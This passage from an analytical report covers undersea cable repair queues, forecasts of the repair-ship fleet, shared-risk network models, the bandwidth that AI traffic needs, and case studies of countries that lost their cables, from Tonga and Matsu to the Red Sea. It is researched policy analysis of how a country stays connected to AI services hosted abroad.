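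The average wait may also mislead. If 180 of 200 repairs start after 20 days and the other 20 start after 320 days because of a war or a legal dispute, the mean is 50 days, although nine in ten cables wait no longer than before. Owners can also postpone repairing a shunt fault while the cable still works, which lengthens the average without cutting anyone off.

Outsiders cannot easily test these explanations. The ICPC builds its *Global Comparison of Repair Commencement Times* from anonymised data from maintenance agreements and repair authorities, releases the report on request, and publishes only aggregates. The ICPC says it aims to persuade governments to issue permits faster, so it has an interest in the permit explanation. That explanation still has support from the people who do the work. In the survey by Constable and colleagues, most of the 62 respondents called government regulation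 the industry's biggest challenge.

### How many cables are waiting at once

A result from queueing theory, Little's law, converts these figures into the number of cables that are waiting on an average day:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of cables waiting for repair, *λ* is the rate at which new faults arrive and *W* is the average wait. With 200 faults a year and a 50-day wait, *L* is 200 ÷ 365 × 50, or about 27 cables. With a 20-day wait it is about 11. At 150 faults a year, *L* would be about 21 for the 50-day wait and 8 for the 20-day wait.

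The law holds whatever order the ships work in and however unevenly the waits are distributed, provided that the averages are stable over a long period, so it does not hold for a single bad week. The number of waiting cables also includes those with shunt faults that still carry traffic, so 27 cables waiting does not mean 27 cables out of service.

The same formula gives the number of ships at work. Constable and colleagues' fleet model implies that an average repair occupies a ship for about 16 days. At 200 repairs a year, about nine of the world's 22 or so repair ships would be busy at any time. An average of 27 cables therefore wait while more than half of the fleet is not repairing cables, because those ships are in dry dock, on other jobs or in a different ocean from the faults. This fits the ITU's view that a global shortage of ships does not cause most of the delay, but it does not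 rule out a shortage in Asia.

Longer waits for repairs leave a country more exposed even if cables break no more often. A country with three cables can usually absorb the loss of one. If the repair takes 50 days to begin instead of 20, a second cable has two and a half times as long to fail before work on the first starts.

### The forecast to 2040

Constable and colleagues expect the number of cable repairs a year to rise 36% by 2040. They also expect that 15 repair ships will need to be replaced and at least five more added in Asia, at a cost of about $3 billion.

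The projection starts with the cable in service at the end of 2025, about 1.6 million kilometres. It adds 1.6 million kilometres of new cable, based on signed contracts, planned projects and the dates when 12 major routes would run out of capacity. It then subtracts about 845,000 kilometres of old cable, assuming that cables with repeaters retire after 25 years and those without after 35. The result is 2.4 million kilometres, an increase of 48%.

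Next they multiply the cable length in each region by that region's repair rate in 2020–2024, which the data company OceanIQ supplied. They assume the rate falls by 5% every five years. Under this assumption, repairs rise from about 210 in 2025 to 287 in 2040.

The estimate of how many repair ships are needed multiplies the number of repairs by the usual length of a repair in each region, and assumes that a ship can work 210 days a year. This is 60% of the 350 days it could be available, a ceiling chosen to keep queues from forming. On this basis, the world needs the equivalent of 16 ships in 2025 and 21.7 in 2040. The existing fleet is large enough everywhere except Asia.

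If ships are replaced after 40 years of service, 15 will retire by 2040, 13 of them by 2035. Twenty new ships that can both lay and repair cable would cost about $3 billion, at $145–155 million each. Twenty ships built only for repair would cost $2.1–2.4 billion, at $105–120 million each.

The number of ship replacements is more certain than the growth in repairs, because ships age predictably. The growth in repairs depends heavily on the assumed 5% decline in the fault rate. If the decline were 2.5% or 7.5%, the number of ships needed in 2040 would be 24.1 or 19.5, respectively. Repairs could also grow less than any of these assumptions imply. Between 2015 and 2024, the length of cable in service grew by 50% while the number of repairs did not grow. If that happened again, the next 48% of growth in cable length would add no repairs. However, the regional data for 2020–2024 show no clear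 decline in the fault rate, and the largest share of new cable will go into the waters around Southeast Asia, where faults are most common.

The forecast is also weakest in East and Southeast Asia, where it matters most, because the two cooperative zones that cover the region declined to supply data on their repairs and ships. The model omits the time a country's own ministries take to issue permits, which could delay repairs even with all 20 new ships nearby.

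Investors may not order the ships in time. A new one takes three to five years to design and build. Operators used to save money by converting vessels from the oil and gas industry, but a conversion that cost $38 million in 2019 would cost $95–130 million in 2025. Short contracts also make borrowing harder. The Yokohama zone began in 1997 with 15-year contracts, which helped operators finance new ships, but later switched to five-year contracts. According to the ITU, banks then became reluctant to lend, and operators kept using their old ships.

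### Repairs during a war

The peacetime repair system relies on faults happening a few at a time. Nikolich and Gallo argue in the defence publication War on the Rocks that an attacker would only need to damage cables in several places faster than ships could repair them, not destroy the whole network.

Suppose that 15 cables fail in one region in the same week and each takes a ship 16 days to repair. Five available ships would repair three cables each and finish in 48 days. With only three ships, each would have to repair five cables, and the work would take 80 days. Permits, bad weather, a shortage of spares or further attacks would add to both figures.

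War could reduce the number of available repair ships. Ordinary marine insurance excludes war damage, so owners need separate cover, which insurers can reprice or withdraw at short notice. Nikolich and Gallo list insurance among the conditions for any wartime repair, along with the ship's location, its flag, its legal owner, a trained crew and spare parts. A repair ship is also an easy target because it cannot move while its technicians join the cable. The ICPC advises governments to work with the industry to protect repair ships in conflict areas.

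The other difficulty is who controls the ships. The Yokohama zone relies on three operators, one Japanese, one South Korean and one Chinese. The Chinese operator, S.B. Submarine Systems in Shanghai, has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. Its majority owner is China Communications Services, which a state-owned telecoms group controls. Nikolich and Gallo point out that in a conflict over Taiwan, China could keep its ships in port and would not have to sabotage anything. The zone has the equivalent of only two full-time ships, so losing one operator would matter, though four ships under a separate private agreement also serve the Asia-Pacific and would soften the loss.

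Ending the dependence in advance also costs money. If Chinese cable owners left the shared agreements and used their own ships, the remaining owners in cooperative zones would have to spread the fixed costs over fewer kilometres of cable.

The United States has had no government-operated repair ship since the navy retired the *Zeus* in 2025. It relies on the Cable Security Fleet, a federal programme that pays the owners of privately operated, American-flagged cable ships to make them available when the government needs them. Nikolich and Gallo want Congress to expand the programme and create an authority with emergency powers to decide which cables are repaired first. The European Commission similarly concluded in its 2025 action plan on cable security, quoted by Constable and colleagues, that Europe's repair ships cope well with ordinary damage but are too few for simultaneous attacks in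 several seas.

All of this is inferred from how the repair fleet is organised. The ICPC believes there has been no verified case of state sabotage of a cable since the Second World War, so there is no modern record of how quickly ships repair cables under attack.

### Why the world rate does not give one country's risk

It is tempting to divide 200 faults by the number of countries, or by the number of cables, and call the result a country's risk of isolation. Where a cable lies matters far too much for this to work. The forecast's regional figures for 2025 give these rates:

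| Region | Repairs a year | Cable (thousand km) | Repairs per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Pacific, including the South China Sea | 90 | 280 | 3.2 |
| Mediterranean | 15 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Northwest Pacific | 28 | 197 | 1.4 |
| Northeast Atlantic | 22 | 190 | 1.2 |
| Northwest Atlantic | 11 | 172 | 0.6 |
| South Pacific | 3 | 87 | 0.3 |
| Northeast Pacific | 2 | 144 | 0.1 |
| World | 212 | 1,611 | 1.3 |

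A 2,000-kilometre cable would need a repair about every 19 months at the Southwest Pacific fault rate and about every 36 years at the Northeast Pacific rate. If each repair waited 50 days for a ship, the Southwest Pacific cable would spend an average of 32 days a year waiting. Fault rates also vary widely within each region, because faults cluster in shallow water near busy ports and fishing grounds.

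A second cable helps, but less than it would if cables failed independently. If they did, two such cables would both be awaiting repair for about three days a year. But cables often share a strait, a stretch of seabed or a landing station, so one accident can damage several. In 2008 a single ship dragged its anchor for 300 kilometres off Sicily and damaged six. Three days is therefore the least a planner should expect for two cables that run close together, although a cable with a shunt fault may still carry traffic while it awaits repair.

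A country can also lose its foreign AI without being cut off from the internet, and fault counts don't record this. If its remaining cables lead to a neighbour but have too little capacity to reach the data centre that hosts its hospitals' model, email may still arrive while requests to the model time out.

A government that wants its own figure has to collect the data itself, because the ICPC treats the routes and fault histories of individual cables as confidential to their owners. Some governments already have reporting rules that let them do this. Since January 2024 the United States has fully enforced rules requiring cable operators to report significant outages, and the European Union's NIS2 directive requires digital infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to national authorities.

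## Network models: shared landing points and what a damaged link can still carry

A country with several cables is cut off only if they all fail at the same time, which depends on what the cables share, such as a landing point. Researchers study this with network models that represent countries and landing stations as points and cables as links. They remove some of the links and work out which countries are still connected. Planners also need to know how much traffic AI requests generate, because a surviving link may not have enough capacity to carry it.

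### Four cables and one building

Suppose a country has four cables, and each is out of service 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If they fail independently, the probability that all four are down at a given moment is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00000016

which comes to about five seconds a year. Now suppose that all four come ashore at one landing station, and that fires, floods and power failures close it 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. The country loses its connection when the station is down, and also when the station works but all four cables are broken:

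0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.00100016

This is about 6,000 times the first result, even though the station is down far less often than any of the cables. A fifth cable to the same station would barely change the total, but moving two of the four cables to a second station would help much more. Each station and its pair of cables would then be unusable about 0.14% of the time, and both would be unusable at once for about a minute a year, if no single event could close both stations.

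These percentages are illustrative, and planners can rarely look up the real ones. But cables cluster for commercial reasons. The ITU estimates that following an established route, where stations, power equipment and regulations already exist, cuts the cost of a new cable by 15 to 30%. The ITU also encourages shared landing facilities in poorly served regions, to avoid duplicating vulnerable stations, as long as the routes stay diverse. A small island may only be able to afford a second cable if it shares a station with the first, and the second cable would still help keep the island connected if a trawler or an anchor damaged the first.

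### Measuring how much separate routes share

Engineers call links that run through the same trench or building a shared risk link group. A telecoms company usually knows which of its links are grouped this way, but outsiders rarely see this information, so few researchers have modelled these groups. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) did model them, and found that internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic directly to each other, do much to keep the national network working when grouped links fail. Exchange points would help an Australian hospital reach a model hosted in Australia, but they cannot replace a lost connection to a model overseas.

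Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, looked for shared routes using only public data. A company that buys a backup connection can check that the two paths have no network and no router link in common, but both providers may still rent fibre in the same trench. Sahoo and Acharya call this *illusory resilience* and define an index for it:

index = hazard of the physical parts that both paths use ÷ hazard of all the physical parts that either path uses

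The index is 0 if the paths share no physical parts and 1 if they share all of them. If two paths use five equally hazardous parts between them and share one, the index is 0.2. Sahoo and Acharya could not calculate the index for real paths because carriers keep most of the necessary details private. Instead, they ran three tests on public data and checked how often each gave a positive result for pairs that should have little in common.

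The first test used a public TeleGeography map with 68 cables and 606 landing points on 12 mostly intercontinental routes. Sahoo and Acharya counted two cables on the same route as sharing a hazard if both had a landing point in the same coastal zone, with a radius of 25 kilometres.

| Route | Cable pairs sharing a landing zone |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 100% |
| India–Gulf | 100% |
| Red Sea | 81% |
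| Australia | 81% |
| East Africa | 71% |
| Caribbean | 67% |
| Baltic | 67% |
| West Africa | 57% |
| Transpacific | 52% |
| Southeast Asia | 50% |
| United States–South America | 40% |
| Transatlantic | 31% |

Using a radius of 10 or 50 kilometres instead changed no figure by more than 20 percentage points. The table measures exposure to shared hazards, and two cables that share a stretch of coast may go for decades without failing together. It also overstates the problem for some countries, because it counts two cables as sharing a hazard if they land near each other in just one country, and a long cable may land in ten. To get a national figure, a government would need to count only the landings that serve its own country.

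Sahoo and Acharya checked the test against 11 pairs of cables, each pair damaged by a single event in 2024. Ten of the 11 pairs shared a landing zone, compared with only 10% of cable pairs on different routes. The exception was a pair in the Baltic with landing points 357 kilometres apart. A dragged anchor probably damaged those two cables, about a day apart.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 11 pairs come from only four events, including six pairs from one suspected underwater rockslide off West Africa. Two of the three Red Sea pairs include a cable that is missing from the paper's own list of the cables cut there. Comparing the 11 pairs with pairs on different routes is also a weak test, because sharing a landing zone is common on the routes where the damage occurred. If 11 pairs were picked at random from those routes, about seven would share a zone. A shared landing zone is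 therefore a good reason to ask the cable owners for their exact routes, as Sahoo and Acharya also recommend, but it cannot predict joint failure.

The second test measured how often 47 large network operators in ten regions listed the same buildings in PeeringDB, a public directory of where operators connect to each other. For each of the 1,081 pairs of operators, Sahoo and Acharya divided the number of buildings that both used by the number that either used. The average overlap was 9.4% for operators in the same region and 2.4% for operators in different regions. One campus housed 18 of the 47 operators, so a fire or power failure there could affect many customers who thought they had bought independent connections. Operators fill in the directory themselves, and a listing doesn't prove that a particular customer's traffic passes through the building.

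When a network can no longer reach some addresses, it withdraws the route to them, and public archives record the withdrawal. Sahoo and Acharya replayed these records for half an hour before and after the 2024 cable damage in the Red Sea, West Africa, East Africa and the Baltic, and that year's earthquake in Taiwan, which left international cables largely intact. They expected networks that depended on cables damaged in the same incident to withdraw routes within the same minute.

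Researchers monitored 12 pairs of network groups and found no same-minute matches in their real failures. When they shifted one group's record in time, so that any match would be a coincidence, they found same-minute matches in 44% of 24,000 trials. They rejected the test because it found more matches in the scrambled data than in the real failures. The real withdrawals came in waves. One hour of the Red Sea failure contained 648,101 of them, and in East Africa the affected groups peaked in different minutes. A government therefore cannot use this method to work out from public routing records which of its routes fail together. Users may experience a cut as a period of erratic service while networks search for new routes.

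### Simulating the loss of cables worldwide

Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *Bitcoin Under Stress*, simulated cable losses across 225 countries. They studied Bitcoin, a digital currency that depends on thousands of computers, called nodes, exchanging transaction records. Their model has 354 cable links between pairs of countries and 325 links across land borders. It works in four steps:

1. Remove a share of the cable links at random. Land links never fail.
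2. Find the largest group of countries that can still reach each other.
3. Count every node outside that group as lost.
4. Check whether the networks that host the remaining nodes can still reach each other.

Wu and Neumueller ran this 1,000 times for each share of cable links and recorded the share at which more than 10% of the nodes dropped out. With node locations from each year between 2014 and 2025, this took the random loss of 72% to 92% of the links. When they started with the links that the most routes depended on, removing 20% was enough. Past events also suggest that Bitcoin can tolerate ordinary faults, since 87% of the confirmed cable faults that they could match to node counts changed the number of nodes by less than 5%.

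The result is much less reassuring for foreign AI than for Bitcoin, because a Bitcoin node can work with almost any other node, whereas a request to an AI model has to reach one of the data centres that host it. Nodes also cluster in well-connected countries, so the worldwide total hides local losses. The West African cable damage of March 2024 temporarily cut the region's reachable nodes by 44%, but the region had only five to seven of them.

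If 20% of cable links fail at random, a level at which the simulation shows almost no effect worldwide, an island with one link has a 20% chance of being cut off. The chance falls to 4% with two links and 0.16% with four, assuming the links fail independently and the countries at the other end stay connected. The assumption that land links never fail helps countries with land neighbours but not islands.

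The model also treats a link as either working or broken, so a country that has lost nine-tenths of its capacity counts as fully connected, even though its people may be unable to load a web page.

### How much traffic AI requests generate

Text exchanges with language models use little data. Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, sent 1,000 school mathematics problems to each of several language models and recorded the traffic. A question and its answer took 7,593 bytes on average, including the messages that set up the encrypted connection.

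Suppose a country of ten million people sends ten million text requests a day, and allow 10 kilobytes for each, about a third more than Koneva and colleagues measured. The average load is

10,000,000 × 10,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 9 Mbit/s

which is about the same as two people watching high-definition video. If a tenth of the day's requests arrive in the busiest hour, the load in that hour is about 22 Mbit/s.

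Other uses need much more capacity:

| Use | Assumptions | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Text requests | 10 million a day, 10 kB each | 9 Mbit/s |
| Coding agents | 100,000 developers, 200 model calls each in an eight-hour day, 500 kB per call | 2.8 Gbit/s |
| Voice | 100,000 simultaneous calls at 64 kbit/s in each direction | 6.4 Gbit/s each way |
| Video | 100,000 simultaneous viewers at 5 Mbit/s | 500 Gbit/s |

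Coding agents use so much data because they often resend a long context, including program files and earlier messages, with each call to the model. One call can upload hundreds of kilobytes to get back a few lines. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded coding session in which one human instruction led to 24 prompts in 15 minutes. At that pace, the 200 calls in the table take about two hours. Some services store earlier context on their own computers, which reduces the upload.

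Voice is the most important of these uses for a hospital with an AI scribe. A ten-minute consultation at 64 kbit/s, the bandwidth Microsoft requires for Dragon Copilot, uses 4.8 megabytes. Its transcript, roughly 1,500 words, takes up about 9 kilobytes. If the hospital transcribed the speech on its own computers and sent only the text abroad, it would need about 1/500 of the capacity. Small speech models can already transcribe on ordinary hardware.

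The estimate for text could be too low. The school problems were short, and a doctor who pastes in a patient's history sends far more. Nguyen and colleagues found that a chatbot in a web browser opens several connections and exchanges extra data, whereas software that uses an API needs only one connection. Many services also stream the answer in small pieces, each of which adds some extra data. If all this raised the average request to 100 kilobytes, the load would be 93 Mbit/s, still far less than voice or video. Pictures and video could raise the load much further. In their forecast for four to six years ahead, Koneva and colleagues assume an average response of 50 megabytes, at which ten million requests a day would need 46 Gbit/s.

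Measurements from a mobile network also suggest that AI is still a small part of total traffic. Ericsson's *Exploring GenAI’s impact in 2025* (2025) put generative AI apps at 0.06% of the data, and IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026) put them at 0.31% by autumn 2026. About 30% of this AI traffic was upload, compared with roughly 10% of mobile traffic in general. The figures cover 29 apps on a single operator's network, and they miss AI that runs inside other software. Still, if that network lost 99% of its capacity, it could carry about three times the traffic the AI apps used.

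Cruzes rates inference as having high network demand and argues that it has to stay close to users. He is comparing it with other types of AI work and writing about the infrastructure of large data centres. A data centre that serves millions of people needs very fast connections, but each person's text uses little of that capacity.

### What satellites and microwave links can carry

A household dish for a low-orbit satellite service such as Starlink typically downloads at 100 Mbit/s or more and uploads at 10 to 30 Mbit/s. In theory, one such dish could carry the country's ten million text requests, even in the busiest hour. Relying on a single dish would be unsafe for services such as hospitals, but a few dozen at different sites would provide ample capacity for text.

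Voice is harder to carry by satellite. The 100,000 calls need 6.4 Gbit/s in each direction, and dishes in the same area share the capacity of the satellites overhead, so adding more dishes eventually stops helping. Large geostationary satellites can carry hundreds of gigabits per second, but that capacity is spread over whole continents and shared with other customers. Even a small country's normal video traffic would exceed the capacity of any satellite backup it could realistically buy.

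Microwave links send data by radio between towers within line of sight of each other, often about 50 kilometres apart. One link typically carries from a few hundred megabits to a few gigabits per second, which is plenty for text and might be enough for part of the voice traffic. A country with a connected neighbour can build a chain of towers to the border, but a remote island is too far from other land to do this.

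Satellite backup also has dependencies. The signal has to come down at a ground station still connected to the wider internet, so a station that relies on the broken cable is useless. The satellite operator is often a foreign company, whose government could order it to stop service.

The delay that makes geostationary satellites a poor fit for live speech matters less for text. A new encrypted connection usually needs three round trips before the first word of the answer can arrive. Over a geostationary satellite, that adds about 1.4 seconds, or half a second if the software keeps the connection open. The model may take several seconds to start answering, so a doctor asking one question might hardly notice the delay. But an agent that makes 200 calls one after another would spend more than a minute and a half on satellite delay, even with an open connection.

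### Why the text may still not get through

Suppose the country normally uses 500 Gbit/s of international capacity and a cut removes 99% of it, leaving 5 Gbit/s. Its text requests would need about 0.2% of what remains, so text inference could continue if routers sent that traffic first.

If no traffic has priority, it all competes for the remaining capacity. When packets arrive at a router faster than it can send them on, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router discards any more that arrive. A 10-kilobyte exchange takes about seven full-sized packets. All seven get through on the first attempt 93% of the time at a loss rate of 1%, but only 21% of the time at 20%. The computers have to resend any that are lost.

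Lost packets also cause computers to slow down, because the standard method for sharing a link treats loss as a sign of congestion. A common approximation for the speed of one connection is

speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate)

With packets of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of half a second and a loss rate of 1%, a connection runs at about 285 kbit/s. At that speed, a short text request takes 0.3 seconds, but transferring a coding agent's 500 kilobytes takes 14 seconds. Newer transmission methods handle loss better, but they can't add capacity to the link. Software often makes the congestion worse by automatically repeating requests that time out. If every failed request triggers three more, the load rises when the link is least able to carry it.

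This kind of congestion has already happened despite backup routes. The ITU reports that when two cables broke at the same time in southern Africa in 2020, and again in 2023, other cables kept the region connected, but severe slowdowns disrupted cloud services.

Routers can give some traffic priority. They read a mark on each packet and serve the marked ones first. The difficulty lies in deciding which packets deserve the mark, and in getting everyone along the path to respect it:

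- Encryption hides the content of a request. An internet provider can see the destination address, but a cloud company may use the same addresses for AI, shopping sites and games.
- A hospital and a student writing an essay may call the same model. The provider would have to know which customers are essential, and somebody would have to keep that list up to date.
- Answers come from abroad, so they queue at the far end of the narrow link, on equipment that a foreign carrier or satellite company runs. Domestic routers cannot reorder that queue.
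- Net neutrality rules may restrict favouritism. European Union rules let providers manage exceptional congestion but require them to treat equivalent kinds of traffic equally, so a government might need a specific law to put hospitals first.
- A model request is useless without its supporting services. If the sign-in server or the system that looks up internet addresses is stuck in the ordinary queue, the request never starts.

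A government could avoid much of this by setting up two relay servers, one at home and one abroad, and having essential services send all their AI requests through the one at home. Providers on both sides would only have to recognise the two relays' addresses and reserve capacity between them. The domestic relay could also reject images, shorten long contexts and delay routine requests until night. It would be a single point of failure, so it would need a second site, and hospitals would have to send their requests through it in normal times to know that it works.

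The ITU recommends that countries adopt technical and operational protocols for switching to satellite, microwave or other backups during long cable outages. For AI, such a protocol would have to include a list of essential users and a contract with the foreign carrier. Both take far longer to arrange than a dish takes to install.

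## Case reports: places that lost their cables

By the calculations above, a country's text requests would fit through a badly damaged link if other traffic did not crowd them out. Real outages show whether other traffic does crowd them out, and what people do when that happens. Cables broke in the first five cases below, while in the last, drones damaged data centres but the region's cables kept working.

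| Place and date | What failed | What was left | How long | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | The only international cable and the only domestic one | Nothing at first, then under 1% of capacity | 38 days for the international cable, 18 months for the domestic one | Improvised satellite links |
| Matsu islands, February 2023 | Both cables to Taiwan | About a quarter of capacity, later about 45% | 50 days | Microwave |
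| Vietnam, February 2023 | Five international cables | Slower service | Nine months to full repair | Fibre across land borders |
| West Africa, March 2024 | Four cables off Côte d'Ivoire | Very different amounts in different countries | Several weeks | Undamaged cables |
| Red Sea, February 2024 and September 2025 | Several cables in one corridor | Most traffic, over longer routes | Months for the 2024 repairs | Rerouting |
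| Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, March 2026 | Amazon data centres | The cables | Still offline six months later | Data centres in other regions |

### Tonga: one cable and an unfinished backup

Tonga is a Pacific kingdom of about 105,000 people. In January 2022 it had a single international cable, which ran 827 kilometres to Fiji, and a domestic cable from the main island, Tongatapu, to the islands in the north. On 15 January an undersea volcano erupted. Part of the column of ash and rock fell into the sea and sent fast flows of debris along the seabed. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (Clare, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these flows broke the domestic cable first and the international one 74 minutes later. Backup satellite links started five days afterwards, with less than 1% of the normal capacity.

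The ministry that led Tonga's disaster response had no internet, email or fixed-line telephones, according to New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2022). It used a satellite phone to ask the ITU for help. ITU's *Restoring connectivity in Tonga through collaborative disaster response* (2022) describes how a local team found a satellite terminal at the airport weather office and turned it towards another satellite. This gave the weather service the data it needed to watch the volcano. The team then connected terminals by hand for other government offices.

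Tonga had tried to buy a proper backup. After a blackout in 2019, it agreed a long-term contract with the satellite operator Kacific to connect hospitals and schools on the remote islands. NUPI, a Norwegian foreign policy institute, reports that the two sides disagreed about money and never finalised the deal.

The clearest harm was to household income. RNZ's *Tonga* (2022) reports that four in five Tongan households receive money from relatives abroad, and that these payments equal about 40% of the country's economic output. Western Union, MoneyGram and the other usual services went offline. Bangkok Post's *Tongans continue cleanup after massive eruption* (2022) describes people queuing when limited money services reopened in the capital a week after the eruption. In early February a board member of the New Zealand-Tonga Business Council said demand was nearly three times what the remittance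 companies could handle.

Ordinary banking recovered faster. An ANZ executive told Loop Nauru that the bank's cash machines, card payments and international transfers were working again "in a matter of days", because staff in Fiji could process the transactions. Payment messages are small, so a low-bandwidth satellite link can carry many of them. The executive spoke for only one bank, and the patchy connections that RNZ reported were probably closer to what most families experienced. Even so, the Tonga Development Bank's digital service carried more than A$2.7 million from Australia and New Zealand in the first weeks of the year, much of it after the eruption, according to IFC's *Tongans dig deep as island nation recovers from volcano blast*.

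Medical care continued without a connection, but reporting suffered. *Tonga national emergency medical team response to the 2022 Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha’apai* (Sifa, Fusi and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical team that treated 381 patients on four of the worst-hit islands, 297 of them for long-term illnesses. The team had one satellite phone and called the health ministry once a day, but it could not send the standard data that health authorities use to spot outbreaks. Its first members had left without their full kit, partly because the telephone lines were down.

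It is hard to say how much of Tonga's hardship came from losing the cable, because the tsunami had destroyed homes and a health centre, and ash and waves had affected 84% of the population. The lost remittances are better evidence of the cable's effect than most, because the senders and their money were safely abroad but the connection was missing.

The repair ship *Reliance* was due in Tonga from Papua New Guinea about two weeks after the eruption. Its crew took 20 days to replace 92 kilometres of cable, and service returned on 22 February, 38 days after the break, according to *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (Tomé, 2022). Tonga had too little spare cable, so three other cable owners supplied 89 kilometres. This repair left too little spare cable to fix the domestic cable. Making a new length took seven months, shipping it took four, and the repair ship took two more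 to arrive. The repair then took eight days, ending an 18-month wait.

The domestic cable failed again on 29 June 2024. Operators moved the northern islands to satellite links, and the newspaper Matangi Tonga reported that quality dropped at busy times and recovered afterwards.

Australia and New Zealand are paying A$54.6 million for a second international cable to Tonga. According to AIFFP's *Expanding digital connectivity in Tonga via a second international undersea cable* (2026), a factsheet from an Australian infrastructure fund, it will land on the northern island of Vava'u and is due for completion in 2026. The separate landing point will help the north, but Tongatapu, where about 70% of Tongans live, can use the new cable only through the domestic one. Another eruption like the one in 2022, which broke both existing cables within hours, would leave Vava'u connected but cut off Tongatapu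 again.

### Matsu: the same failure with two different backups

The Matsu islands belong to Taiwan but lie less than 20 kilometres from the Chinese coast. In 2023 they had about 13,000 residents and two cables to Taiwan's main island. Ships damaged one cable on 2 February and the other on 8 February. Almost nobody noticed the first fault, according to a resident's account in The Diplomat, *After Chinese Vessels Cut Matsu Internet Cables, Taiwan Shows Its Communications Resilience* (2023). After the second, the islands depended on a microwave link from a mountain in Taipei, across some 200 kilometres of sea. The link carried 2.2 Gbit/s, while Matsu normally used 8 to 9.

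Text messages took 15 to 20 minutes to send, websites barely loaded, and video and audio were impossible. Divided equally, the 2.2 Gbit/s available would have given each of the 13,000 residents about 170 kbit/s, which is plenty for text and more than twice what Microsoft asks for to run its Dragon Copilot scribe. But government agencies, military units, hospitals and the telecoms company's own offices had priority, and everyone else's traffic had to wait.

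On 6 March engineers raised the link's capacity by 73%, to 3.8 Gbit/s. The delay for a text message fell by more than 90%, to about a minute, websites opened again, and local businesses resumed much of their online work. The extra capacity probably let the queue of waiting traffic drain. For a government choosing a backup, going from a quarter of normal capacity to nearly half could improve service by far more than the increase in bandwidth.

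Hospitals had priority on the link, but Tong (2026) reports in *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* that residents still struggled to book medical appointments. Patients on the slow part of the link may be unable to reach a hospital on the fast part. Businesses lost online orders and hotel reservations. Some residents bought Chinese SIM cards to pick up a signal near the coast, and others sat outside the telecoms company's shops on winter nights to use the wifi. Tong argues that emergency planners need a stricter definition of continuity than having a signal.

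The Matsu outage lasted 50 days, largely because Taiwan had no repair ship of its own and the foreign ones were busy. Both cables had also been down in May 2022, but that outage ended after about ten days because the operator had already booked a ship to repair the earlier fault. A country can cheaply reduce the risk of a long outage by booking a ship when one cable fails, even if the other is carrying all the traffic.

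Matsu's cables had often broken before the 2023 outage. The telecoms company counted five cases of damage in 2021 and four in 2022 (Taipei Times, 2023). Most such faults did not overlap and went unnoticed, so the 2023 outage shows how bad a double failure can be, but it is not typical of Matsu's cable faults.

Both cables failed again in January 2025, but this time the telecoms company switched to its microwave backup within an hour (Taipei Times, 2025). The link could now carry 12.6 Gbit/s, a third more than the islands' weekday peak of 9.5, and satellite dishes provided a further backup. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave priority to government agencies, banks and hospitals, and told residents that they could still withdraw cash. Engineers had one cable partly working by 11:40 the same morning (Taipei Times, 2025, second report). The upgraded system was therefore used for only a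 few hours, too little to test it against bad weather or weeks of continuous load.

On 30 March 2026 a work barge damaged a cable off Dongyin, one of the Matsu islands, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *New Taiwan-Matsu cable boosts communications resilience* (2026) reports that Taiwan's premier launched a new cable to Matsu that September.

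### Vietnam, West Africa and the Red Sea: slower service

Vietnam lost more cables than Tonga but suffered much less. Nikolich and Gallo report that damage hit five of its international cables in February 2023 and that full restoration came nine months later. The country of about 100 million people stayed online because it also has fibre across its land borders and some of the damaged cables still carried part of their traffic. The main complaint was slow access to foreign websites. Vietnam's full repair took about seven times as long as the 38 days Tonga waited for its international cable, so repair time is a poor guide to the harm an outage causes. The land routes have a drawback, because a Vietnamese hospital using them would reach an American model over fibre that a neighbouring state controls.

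Four cables off the coast of Côte d'Ivoire broke on 14 March 2024, probably because of an underwater rockslide. Côte d'Ivoire had a severe outage, while West African countries that could use undamaged cables, such as Google's Equiano, recovered sooner. Jain (2026) writes in *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day* that cable damage that year disrupted banks, payment companies and cloud-based businesses across Africa. Jain is an executive at Tata Communications, which sells network capacity and benefits when companies worry about cables, but these disruptions are not in dispute.

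The same damage affected South Africa, thousands of kilometres away. Microsoft told its cloud customers that the break had reduced the capacity serving its South African data centres, and that cuts in the Red Sea, less than three weeks old and still unrepaired, were also limiting capacity on the continent's east coast. A South African company with one route up each coast would have had good reason to think them independent. No single event could break both, but they were down at the same time because repairs to the Red Sea cables had to wait.

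HGC Global Communications, a Hong Kong operator that used the cables, estimated that the Red Sea cuts of February 2024 affected about a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Operators rerouted the traffic, including eastwards across the Pacific. Repairs took months, partly because ships needed permission to work off Yemen, which was at war.

Cables in the Red Sea broke again in September 2025. Microsoft warned Azure customers that traffic normally routed through the Middle East would be slower while it took other routes, and said other traffic was unaffected. Jain describes the same event as a severe disruption of access across Asia and the Middle East. Both accounts can be right, because a company of Microsoft's size has capacity on many cables and can move its traffic within hours, whereas a small internet provider may have to buy space on a longer route when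 many others want it too.

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, so a detour that adds 10,000 kilometres in each direction adds 100 milliseconds to every exchange. A request from Mumbai to a data centre in London normally takes perhaps 120 milliseconds there and back, which the detour would raise to 220. That exceeds the 200 milliseconds Microsoft prefers for Dragon Copilot but is well within its limit of 500. A coding agent that makes 200 calls in a row would lose 20 seconds. For most uses of a foreign model, this delay is only a nuisance, as long as the longer route has enough capacity.

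### The Gulf in 2026: damaged data centres and threatened cables

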